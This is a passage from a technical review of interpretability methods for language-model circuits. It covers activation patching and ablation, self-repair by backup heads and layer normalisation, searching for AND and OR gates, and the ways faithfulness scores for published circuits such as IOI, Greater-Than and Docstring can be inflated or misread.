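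The corrupted prompts suggest a better explanation. For IOI, they contain three new names, as in "Sarah and Jamie went to the store. April gave an apple to". Knocking out the whole model means running it on this prompt. Nothing in the prompt favors "Mary" over "John", so the average logit difference between them should be close to 0. If the intact model's difference is 3.56, the knockout lowers it by about 3.56.

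Knocking out only the circuit leaves the complement processing the original prompt, in which "John" occurs twice. If the complement gives the repeated name a logit that is, say, 1 higher, the logit difference falls to −1 and the damage rises to 4.56. Shi and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their conclusion that knockout damage under token replacement depends on artefacts of the data.

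Greater-Than leaves similar room for extra damage. The corrupted prompt changes the first year's last two digits to 01. Suppose the original year was 1973 and the model, given 1901, spreads its probability evenly over the endings 02 to 99. It would still put 27% of its probability on endings above 73. A model that combined information from both prompts could do worse by putting nearly all of its probability on earlier years.

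Removing more information therefore does not always do more damage. Replacing all of the model's activations removes at least as much of the original information as replacing some of them, by every measure of the intervention's size, yet it did less harm here. Complete replacement switches the model to another prompt that it can process normally, while partial replacement leaves it with conflicting information. In Li and Janson's terms, some of the damage attributed to the circuit probably comes from spoofing rather than deletion.

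As a simple check, researchers can report the score on the fully corrupted prompt beside the score with the circuit ablated. If ablating the circuit lowers the score more than corrupting the whole prompt does, the extra drop cannot measure how much task information the circuit carried.

### Searching in both directions

The difference between AND and OR gates also affects which circuits an automated search can find. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third type, the ADDER gate, in which each input contributes separately to a sum. Noising and denoising both find all its inputs, because changing any one of them changes the sum.

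Most search methods rely on noising, so they have trouble with OR gates. When ACDC ablates the edge from A, this does no damage because B still works, so ACDC deletes the edge permanently. The edge from B is now the only one left, so ablating it does damage and ACDC keeps it. If the search had started with B, it would have kept A instead. Edge attribution patching estimates each edge's effect with all the others intact, so it misses both edges.

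In a small example model, parts P and Q feed an AND gate, parts R and S feed an OR gate, and the output is the sum of the two gates. The output is 2 when the model is intact and 0 when all four parts are corrupted.

| Parts in the circuit | Output when only these parts are intact | Output when only these parts are ablated |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q and R | 2 | 1 |
| P, R and S | 1 | 0 |
| All four | 2 | 0 |

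The first circuit is fully sufficient, but removing it leaves half of the output intact. The second circuit produces only half of the output on its own, but removing it destroys the output. Chen and colleagues generalize this to circuits built from AND, OR and ADDER gates. They prove that the smallest set of edges with the best sufficiency score contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge per OR gate. They also prove that the smallest set with the best necessity score contains every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge per AND gate. A search that favors small circuits and scores only one of these properties will therefore tend to leave out edges that matter for the other.

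To fix this, they search with both noising and denoising. They classify an edge as AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. The two searches must return about the same number of edges, or many ADDER edges will appear in only one list and be mislabeled.

They tested the method on IOI, Greater-Than and a grammatical agreement task in GPT-2 small, using three search algorithms and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. At equal size, removing a circuit found with both noising and denoising did more damage than removing one found with noising alone. When only the circuit was kept, these two kinds matched the full model about equally well, and circuits found with denoising alone did worse. Circuits found with both also varied less between runs. For one of the algorithms, 1,000-edge IOI circuits differed from each other in about 90 fewer edges on average when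 the search used both.

In the IOI circuit, AND gates usually combine heads that do different jobs, such as the S-inhibition heads and other heads that feed a name mover. OR gates usually combine heads that do the same job, so those heads are interchangeable.

Searching in both directions can still miss inputs that matter. For example, a part might respond whenever at least two of its three inputs are present. Noising one input leaves two, and denoising one input supplies only one, so neither changes the response. Testing each input separately would therefore miss all three in both directions. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their contribution is mainly theoretical, because their circuits are no better than existing ones at reproducing the model's output.

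### Can patching establish that a part is necessary?

In *Position* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that patching experiments alone do not justify claims of necessity. They rely on the causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates three kinds of question. Associational questions are about whether two things occur together. Interventional questions are about what happens on average when someone changes one of them. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different.

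On their account, a typical patching experiment shows that replacing the activations of a set of parts S changes the model's output on average over some prompts. Necessity is a claim about a particular prompt x₀:

y_{S←0}(x₀) ≠ y(x₀).

The left side is the output the model would have produced on x₀ with S set to zero, and the right side is the output it did produce. Answering a counterfactual question like this takes three steps: inferring all the background conditions of the original case, changing S, and working out the result with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues maintain that ordinary patching performs only the second step, because it lacks a causal model that specifies what to hold fixed.

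A strong reply for neural networks is that a researcher who has the weights and the prompt knows everything that determines the output, apart from any random sampling of tokens, which a fixed seed can reproduce. Setting S to zero and running the network again on x₀ therefore gives the left side of the formula directly. In medicine, the background conditions of a patient's recovery are mostly unknown, and nobody can run the same recovery again without the drug. Joshi and colleagues themselves say it is an open question when patching a transformer coincides with a true counterfactual.

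This reply applies only to the claim that the output would have changed on this prompt, with this replacement value and with later parts free to respond. The meaning of "without S" still depends on the replacement value. Opposite effects on different prompts can also cancel out in an average, so researchers should report how the effect varies between prompts as well.

The reply also does not cover claims about concepts. An experimenter can set an activation exactly, but to claim that the model needs its "representation of the subject's name", they must assume that the patch changed only that representation. The earlier results on hidden pathways and linked directions are reasons to doubt this.

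Part of the disagreement is about words. Joshi and colleagues call a part sufficient if intervening on it is enough to change the output. By that definition, a successful noising experiment shows sufficiency, although Heimersheim and Nanda would say it shows that the part is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Both papers still recommend running both noising and denoising experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a stricter standard: patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and the effects should carry over to new examples.

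The objection is most convincing against claims that a circuit is *the* mechanism for a behaviour, because even a perfect counterfactual experiment on one circuit cannot rule out another that would pass the same tests. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. That figure is approximate because language models classified the claims and because it depends on how much causal meaning one reads into verbs such as "encodes".

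*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out that causal effects need not pass along a chain, a problem that better counterfactual experiments would not remove. For example, a model's answer may depend only on whether a certain activation is above 0. If ablating an earlier head lowers that activation from 2 to 1, the answer stays the same, even though setting the activation to 0 could change it. The head can therefore be necessary for the activation's normal value, and the activation necessary for the answer, without the head being necessary for the answer.

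The other problem is overdetermination, in which two parts are each enough to produce the same result. If both inputs of an OR gate are active, turning off either one alone would not change the output, so neither is necessary in the counterfactual sense. It would still be wrong to conclude that neither contributes.

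## Why removing a needed part can leave behaviour unchanged

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small contains a real case of overdetermination. Its three name mover heads write the correct name to the output, but when Wang and colleagues ablated all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They identified the eight heads that most influenced the output after the ablation and called them backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the subject.

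Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Because of it, a small drop in performance is weak evidence that the ablated part contributed little.

### Direct and total effects

The direct effect of a component is how much the model's output changes when that component changes and all other components keep their original outputs. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can calculate the direct effect from how much the component's own vector raises the logit of the correct token. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which also includes the responses of all later components.

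The table uses results from *Conditional Co-Ablation* to show how much each group of heads added directly to the logit difference before and after the researchers zeroed the name movers.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

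The name movers' direct effect was 2.52, but their total effect was 0.28. The backup heads compensated for 1.11 of the loss, and the other heads compensated for slightly more, 1.16. Those other heads include the negative name movers, which reduce the right name's score less once the name movers are removed. Much of the compensation came from this change, which would be missed by counting only the backup heads.

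Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the component's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

### From one circuit to ordinary text

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 had developed backups because dropout trains a network to work with parts missing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. On 1,209 prompts about facts, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In one example, ablating layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more. Self-repair therefore does not require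 dropout, although dropout may have encouraged it in GPT-2.

McGrath and colleagues found two processes that compensate for a removed attention layer. In the first, called the Hydra effect, another layer takes over some of the missing layer's function. The second involves late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's top-ranked token but lower it less when an attention layer that supports the token is missing. In the middle layers, the two processes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the size of the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. Almost all of the compensation at that layer came from the MLP blocks.

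Rushing and Nanda then ablated individual heads on ordinary text, in models of several families and sizes. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes later parts of the model overcorrected, so the model did better without the head.

### Repair by normalisation

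Some of this compensation needs no response from any head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model applies layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length (after centring). Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the model divides everything else by a smaller number, S′, and the remaining contributions grow. The new logit is (S/S′)(logit + ΔDE), which gives

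Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit to (10 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 9.69. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so normalisation has hidden 0.19 of the head's contribution. If the ratio were 1.06, the logit would rise by 0.07, making a helpful head look harmful.

The replacement value affects how often this happens. For one late head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers. They consider this figure rough because they had to cap extreme ratios to calculate it. Researchers can remove this source of repair by keeping S at its original value during the ablation.

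### Backups and counterweights

Rushing and Nanda also traced self-repair to individual MLP neurons that partly cancel an earlier head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, zeroing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Their definition counts the other 0.7 as self-repair. But the head and neuron together added only 0.3 in the intact model, so the ablation correctly measures the head's net contribution, and the direct effect of 1 overstates it.

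Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works like this, through fixed responses that are already present before any ablation. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They moved the signal in those neurons along their scale from +1 (normal) to −1 (reversed), and measured what later units contributed to the answer at each value λ. The contribution E of a later unit roughly followed a straight line:

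E(λ) = own + γλ.

The constant "own" is what the unit contributes when λ is 0, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. A unit with own = 0.3 and γ = −0.3 contributes nothing in the normal state, 0.15 when half of the signal is removed and 0.3 when all of it is removed. An ordinary ablation would make the unit look like a dormant backup that had switched on, even though it follows the same rule throughout.

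Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at λ = +1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91). This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these units, though another smooth curve might fit equally well. There is less evidence from other tasks. On IOI, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

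An experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation* supports the same conclusion. When the researchers weakened the name movers in steps of 25%, the backups' output grew almost evenly, to 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and finally 1.15 times its normal size.

Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far below the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported. Both figures can be right, because reversing a signal does not necessarily shorten the residual stream as removing a head does.

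### Finding backups by ablating twice

If a backup contributes almost nothing until the main component fails, ablating it in the intact model will not reveal it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves this with a small example. Let the output be

q + (1 − q)b,

where q is 1 if the main path works and 0 if someone has removed it, and b is the backup's activation, normally 1. A third part, n, also has activation 1 but does not affect the output.

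| Also ablated | Output with main path intact | Output with main path removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Backup b | 1 | 0 |
| Irrelevant part n | 1 | 1 |

In the intact model, b and n have the same activation, the same gradient (zero) and the same ablation effect, so no score built from these measurements can distinguish them. After the main path is removed, a second ablation does distinguish them.

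The method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set S of primary components that the researcher already knows. For every other component u, it measures the change in the logits from ablating u in the intact model, and again from ablating u after removing S. The score is the growth in the size of that change:

score(u) = size(z_S − z_{S and u}) − size(z − z_u),

where z is the vector of intact logits and the subscripts show what has been ablated. The subtraction matters because some components are important in both states and are not backups. "Size" is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. A change that raises every logit equally has size zero, as it should, since it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

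The researchers took the three name movers as S and ranked the remaining 141 heads of GPT-2 small. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head.

| Replacement | Single ablation | Conditional co-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Resample | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Gaussian | 0.699 | 0.963 |

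The ranking depends on which heads are in S. Replacing S with sets of three other heads that did similar damage at similar depth lowered the AUC to about 0.40. Keeping the normalisation fixed raised the original AUC from 0.941 to 0.983, so rescaling did not produce the result.

Despite the high AUC, the top eight heads under zero ablation included only four of the eight documented backups. Some of the other four may also be real backups. After zeroing the name movers, the researchers held the top eight heads at their normal outputs to stop them from compensating. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the documented backups and 0.27 when they held random heads.

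The benchmark also favours the method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers. The researchers therefore built a second reference set of five heads using only the intact model, and conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on it. But a much simpler score, which requires no removal, measures how closely a head's activity rises and falls with that of the name movers. It reached 0.955 on this set and 0.93 on the original one. The impossibility proof does not rule this out, since it covers only measurements of one component at a time.

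Outside the documented IOI backups, the evidence is weaker. The researchers compared their scores with directly measured repair in 12 cases covering four mechanisms. The correlation was positive in 11 of them, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Researchers must also identify the primary components before they can use the method, and self-repair can hide those too.

### When every patch works and no ablation does

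Patching and ablation can disagree about a component even in a model with no self-repair. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) analyses a network in which several components add to a score. The network treats its input one way if the total is positive and another way if it is negative. Inputs A and B need different treatment, so the intact network gives A a positive score and B a negative one.

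In the simplest example, two components each contribute 1 on input A and −0.5 on input B, so the scores are 2 for A and −1 for B. The table shows what happens to B.

| Intervention on B | Component 1 | Component 2 | Score | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | B |
| Patch component 1 from A | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Patch component 2 from A | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| Zero component 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | B |
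| Zero component 2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | B |
| Zero both | 0 | 0 | 0 | tie |

Patching either component is enough to change the decision, but neither component is necessary, because the other keeps the decision the same when one is zeroed. A patch moves the score by the difference between the component's values on the two inputs (1.5), while zeroing moves it only by the component's value on B (0.5). Khemais proves that neither quantity limits the other. The gap between patching and zeroing comes from the replacement value, and counterfactual ablation would give the same result as the patch. Nothing in this network compensates for a loss, so a gap between patching and ablation is not by itself evidence of self-repair.

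The conditional-collapse theorem describes what happens when someone deletes a whole set of components. Both inputs end up with the average of their original scores if and only if two conditions hold:

1. Nothing that remains distinguishes A from B.
2. The deleted contributions on A and B are equal in size and opposite in sign.

If the original scores are 5 and −1 and the deleted contributions are 3 and −3, both inputs now score 2, and the network takes branch A every time. That is correct for inputs that need A and wrong for inputs that need B, so a researcher who tested only inputs that need A would see no damage.

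Khemais found such one-sided failures in small transformers trained to look up a value from a key that was sometimes disguised. In one network, ablating a single head made the model treat 93% of the plain keys as disguised. Also ablating the MLP block in the same layer restored accuracy on plain keys to 99.7%, but made the model treat 97.7% of the disguised keys as plain. The theorem rarely guarantees such an outcome in practice. An approximate version of its conditions held in only 10% of the cases tested, while both inputs fell on the predicted side in 44.5%.

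### Does a dormant backup belong in the explanation?

Wang and colleagues think an explanation should include redundant parts that the model uses. If two identical circuits feed an OR gate, for example, it should include both. Their completeness test therefore removes the same parts from the circuit and from the full model, and requires the two to remain similar. *Conditional Co-Ablation* applied this test by removing the name movers. The response of the circuit without backups differed from the model's by 0.47 logits, that of the documented circuit by 0.30, and that of the circuit with the method's top eight heads added by 0.24.

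A dormant backup is a harder case than two circuits that both run, because it contributes nothing to the answer on a normal prompt. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility then lies with the component that acted or with the parts that would have replaced it. They suggest using the theory of actual causality, which studies what caused a particular outcome. One approach in that theory is to remove the main component while holding the backup at the value it actually had. On IOI, zeroing the name movers lowers the logit difference by 11% when the backups can respond, and by about a third when they are held at their normal outputs. On this view, the name movers caused the answer, even though the backups would have preserved it without them.

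That division seems right if the question is how the model produced a particular answer. An engineer who wants to prune the name movers or remove the ability to copy names needs an account that includes the backups and the condition under which they take over. The same applies to groups of parts in other architectures. In vision models, for example, Kousar and Zia found that removing several blocks together did far more damage than expected from the single ablations.

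In GPT-2 small, the backup heads are partly active even when nothing has been ablated. They contribute 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model, more than a fifth of the total, and Rushing and Nanda report that backup heads also move names on ordinary text. They suggest that several heads can move names, and that the output of the first to do so signals to later heads that the name has already been moved. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names on IOI as well. A head that appears inactive on one set of prompts may therefore contribute regularly on another.

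## How a faithfulness score is computed and how it can be inflated

Ablating components one at a time can miss those that compensate for each other, so researchers also test whole circuits. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how closely the output still matches the full model's. Papers usually report the result as a single percentage, and defensible choices in the calculation can change it a great deal.

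### From logits to a percentage

For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues reported the percentage of the logit difference recovered:

100 × (circuit's average logit difference) / (full model's average logit difference).

Their circuit scored 87%. With the full model's average at 3.56, that corresponds to a logit difference of about 3.1 for the circuit.

A faithfulness score of 87% does not mean that the circuit contains 87% of the mechanism, because a few missing connections can stop a circuit from working. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes an automatically found circuit that included at least 90% of the nodes in the manual IOI circuit but had a faithfulness of 0%. A similar circuit for Greater-Than scored 51%.

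A score above 100% means the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does, often because the ablation also removed parts of the model that suppress that name. If the full model favors the right name, a score below 0% means the circuit favors the wrong one.

Many later papers measure the score from a floor, which is the score of the model with everything ablated:

faithfulness = (circuit − floor) / (full model − floor).

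Here, a score of 0% means the circuit does no better than the floor, 100% means it equals the full model, and a negative score means it does worse than the floor. Which scores count as good therefore depends on the floor. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model and 1.4 for the circuit.

| Corrupted prompt | Floor | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated names | 0 | 40% |
| The same two names, swapped | −3.5 | 70% |

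With swapped names, a circuit that prefers neither name scores 50%, and one that slightly prefers the wrong name can score 49%. In a real experiment, the circuit's logit difference would also depend on the corrupted prompt, but the same percentage would still mean different things on the two scales.

### Weak floors and clipped scores

The floor should be the score of an empty circuit under the same intervention used to score the circuit. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses two different interventions. To test a circuit of MLP neurons, it replaces the activations of the other MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards with their means, and leaves the attention heads and all earlier layers intact. But for the floor, it ablates every attention head and MLP neuron in the model.

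Suppose the full model scores 1.0, total ablation gives 0.2 and the circuit gives 0.9. The faithfulness score is then (0.9 − 0.2)/(1.0 − 0.2), or 88%. But if the model still scored 0.7 with all the late neurons ablated, the chosen neurons would have recovered only 0.2 of the 0.3 lost, or 67%. The intact attention heads and early layers would account for the other 0.5 of the circuit's 0.7 gain over total ablation.

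A faithfulness percentage computed without a floor can be inflated even more. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* keeps only the selected attention heads of a Llama model and divides the resulting accuracy by the model's normal accuracy. On sentiment classification in Buginese, an Indonesian local language, the circuit in the 1-billion-parameter model scored 102.55%, but random heads from outside the circuit scored 87.76%. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy by only 17%, so any set of heads was likely to score high on this task.

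The results for the Indonesian language itself are more informative. The circuit scored 81% and the random heads scored 43%. If the scale is reset so that the random heads score zero, the circuit scores (81 − 43)/(100 − 43), or 67%. The paper attributes the random heads' scores to redundancy and self-repair, but guessing could also contribute, since a classifier that has lost all relevant information still gets some answers right by chance.

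Clipping can also improve a score. If a circuit scores 100% on half of the prompts and −100% on the other half, its average is 0%. Raising the negative scores to zero before averaging makes the average 50%. Capping scores at 100% makes a circuit that overshoots the model by 40% look perfect.

### Six choices behind one score

Miller and colleagues identify six choices that define an ablation test of a circuit.

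| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | whole heads and MLP blocks, the separate inputs of each head, neurons, or sparse features |
| Component type | nodes, edges, or complete paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | zero, mean, another input's activation, or noise |
| Token positions | every position, or only particular ones |
| Direction | remove the clean signal from a clean run, or restore it in a corrupted run |
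| Set | the circuit or its complement |

No two of the seven earlier studies reviewed made all six choices the same way. Researchers also choose how to measure the output, for example by logit difference or accuracy.

Ablating complete paths lets researchers test the most specific claims, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so they usually ablate nodes or edges instead.

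### Re-testing published circuits

Wang and colleagues described their IOI circuit as a set of edges, but tested it by ablating nodes at particular token positions. They replaced the ablated values with averages over about seven prompts per sentence template, each prompt containing three unrelated names. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with 100 such prompts and varied the method.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
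|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | substantially higher |
| Use resampled activations instead of means | lower |
| Ablate at every token position instead of chosen ones | lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | higher |
| Use prompts in which the repeated name comes first, not second | higher |

The effect of resampling was statistically significant when they ablated nodes (p = 0.00001) but not when they ablated edges.

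The version closest to the original hypothesis ablates edges and distinguishes between token positions. Its median score was well over 100%, meaning that on a typical prompt the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than GPT-2 small did. This counts against the hypothesis, because the circuit probably omits connections that normally weaken that preference. Miller and colleagues note that if Wang and colleagues had seen scores like this, they would have had much less confidence in their circuit and might have chosen different edges.

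The Docstring circuit's score also depended on the method. Its discoverers had specified edges and token positions, but they tested the circuit by ablating nodes with resampled activations, without distinguishing between positions. Their score was the percentage of prompts on which the right argument name had the highest logit. When edges were ablated instead, the circuit scored much higher under mean ablation than under resampling. The discoverers might therefore have trusted their circuit more if they had ablated edges with means, and significantly less if they had ablated edges with resampled activations. Low scores in the tests that distinguished positions also suggested that the circuit's components are important at positions that the hypothesis leaves out.

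The circuit that recalls which sport an athlete plays did far worse under resampling than under mean ablation. Its accuracy under resampling was 0%, the same as the fully ablated model's. But this does not refute the original study, which aimed to find where in the model the recall happens, not to isolate a circuit that could do the whole task.

### Averaging over prompts

Even with the same ablation, researchers can combine the results from different prompts in two ways. A circuit might halve the logit difference on one prompt and double it on another.

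| | Full model | Circuit | Circuit / full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |

The average logit difference is 2.25 for the full model and 1.5 for the circuit. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 67%, while averaging the two percentages gives 125%. The circuit looks too weak by the first method and too strong by the second, although the outputs are the same.

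The ratio of averages is a weighted average of the per-prompt percentages, with each prompt weighted by the full model's logit difference, so prompt 1 counts eight times as much as prompt 2. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. The circuit falls short by 2 on one prompt and overshoots by 0.5 on the other. Its average error is 1.25, which is 56% of the full model's average, rather than the 33% that a reader might infer from a score of 67%.

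Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages. When Miller and colleagues instead averaged the percentages for individual prompts, the IOI scores were substantially higher. Those percentages varied widely. The middle half spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

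Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that most of the extreme scores come from dividing by a number close to zero. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the score is 2,100%, although the two differ by only 0.2. To test this, they searched for a separate circuit for every prompt, so that no circuit had to fit more than one prompt. On one subject–verb agreement template in GPT-2 small, most prompts then had scores close to 100%, but one score was still about 2,000 percentage points away from 100%.

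The worst scores came from prompts on which the full model's output hardly changed between the corrupted and clean versions. The difference between circuit and model, without the division, was usually smaller on those prompts. This pattern broadly held for IOI, Greater-Than and agreement in two small models, with some exceptions.

A fixed number of edges also captures a smaller share of a weak response, so division by a small number is only part of the explanation. Suppose the important edges contribute 3 units on one prompt and 0.3 on another, while many minor edges together contribute 0.3 on both. A circuit containing only the important edges misses 0.3 units both times, but it recovers 91% of the first response and only 50% of the second.

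Wu and colleagues therefore prefer the ratio of averages, which gives little weight to prompts with a weak response. It also matches how most search methods choose edges, which is by adding up each edge's scores over all prompts. Weak responses are a good reason not to average raw percentages, but a weaker reason to call the variation "largely benign", as Wu and colleagues do, because a small omission can change the answer when the model is nearly undecided. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by checking whether the circuit and the model choose the same answer, including when the model is wrong.

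### The worst prompts

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which three published circuits differ most from their models. They measured the KL divergence between the two outputs, which involves no division by the model's logit difference. For each task, they sampled a million pairs of a clean and a corrupted prompt and used the corrupted one for the replacement activations. The table shows the results when they matched the pairs as in the original datasets, so that in IOI, for example, both prompts mentioned the same place and object.

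| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

The Greater-Than circuit performed well even in its ten worst cases, where its most likely answers were all valid years. For IOI, the largest divergence was 15 times the average, and it occurred on ordinary prompts. GPT-2 small completed "Jacob gave a necklace to" with "Stephen", the other person in the sentence, whose logit was more than 3 above any other word's. The circuit completed it with "Jacob", by a margin of more than 6. This is a real failure, not an artefact of a small denominator. The circuit repeated the giver's name in all ten of the worst cases that the paper lists.

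uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also ran a harsher test in which they combined any clean prompt with any corrupted one. They argue that this is fair because the proposed IOI mechanism does not depend on the place or the object. The average divergence rose to 2.09 for Greater-Than, 3.91 for Docstring and 5.15 for IOI. In seven of the ten worst Docstring cases, the replacement activations came from the same corrupted prompt, which had an argument called "file". The circuit predicted "file" in all seven, although the word did not appear in the clean prompt.

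Some published details of the harsher IOI test are inconsistent. For one prompt about a kiss, the paper lists a divergence of 13.35, which would require the circuit to give the model's answer, "Erica", a probability of about one in a million. But the paper also lists "Erica" as the circuit's most likely word. The results for matched pairs are therefore safer to rely on.

Kisses and necklaces often appear among the worst cases, so the researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the IOI circuit become active when the object is romantic. This is still a guess, because the dataset has only eight objects and basketballs also appear among them several times.

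A fairly small sample can sometimes be enough to test the worst cases. The largest divergence among 59 randomly chosen prompts is an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence, because the chance that all 59 divergences fall below that percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. For the 99th percentile, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 prompts give a fairly tight bound at the same confidence. Neither sample can rule out rarer failures. The largest divergence also tends to grow with the number of prompts, so a maximum is hard to interpret without the sample size.

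### Different wordings, different circuits

A random sample covers only the kinds of prompt that the researcher thought to include. Wu and colleagues found that different sentence templates for the same task often led to very different circuits. For example, they tested the circuit from "The senators like to watch television shows and" on the prompt "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb form a probability 0.120 higher than the wrong form. The circuit found for that prompt gave the right form a probability 0.072 higher, but the circuit from the first prompt gave it a probability 0.224 lower. They chose this pair as an illustration, so it does not show how often this happens.

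Circuits still varied with the template in the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues. On the task of closing a quotation mark, circuits from different templates had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in an ordinary model with similar loss. A faithfulness score averaged over templates can therefore combine good results on some wordings with failure on others.

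Drawing new prompts from the same templates also changes which edges a search selects. Wu and colleagues attribute part of this instability to how EAP-IG weights the gradients equally at every step between the corrupted and the clean input. An activation may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next, so they weight each gradient by the activation's change in that step. Their circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and were about as faithful.

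### Scores at different circuit sizes

Researchers often report the smallest circuit that reaches a chosen faithfulness score. *GKnow* (2026), a study of how language models represent gender, sets the threshold at 80% and tests circuit sizes in steps of 10,000 edges. Its circuit for predicting gender from stereotypes was more faithful on a pronoun task than the circuit found for that task. So reaching the threshold is not evidence that a circuit is specific to one task.

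The choice of threshold can also change which of two models seems to have the simpler circuit. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) continued training one version of GPT-2 small normally and another adversarially. In adversarial training, the model learns to predict well despite small, harmful changes that an optimiser makes to its token embeddings. Both versions were still more than 99% accurate on IOI. The table shows the smallest tested number of edges, out of 32,491, that reached each faithfulness score.

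| Faithfulness | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The difference at 70% is fragile because it is only one step on a grid where each size was about double the last, and because the order reversed when Elimadi repeated the comparison with different training text. The large differences at 90% and 95% persisted in that repetition and in all four adversarially trained models that met the study's conditions.

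Elimadi counts a subgraph as a circuit only if it reaches 85%, so a circuit that just passed the 80% test in *GKnow* would not qualify. Neither cutoff has a deeper justification, and the floor affects both. Elimadi's corrupted prompts swap the two names, so if the model is equally confident on both versions of a prompt, a score of 85% means the circuit has 70% of the full model's logit difference, and a score of 95% means it has 90%.

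Mueller and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by averaging over circuit sizes. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a proportion k of the edges, their two measures are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk.

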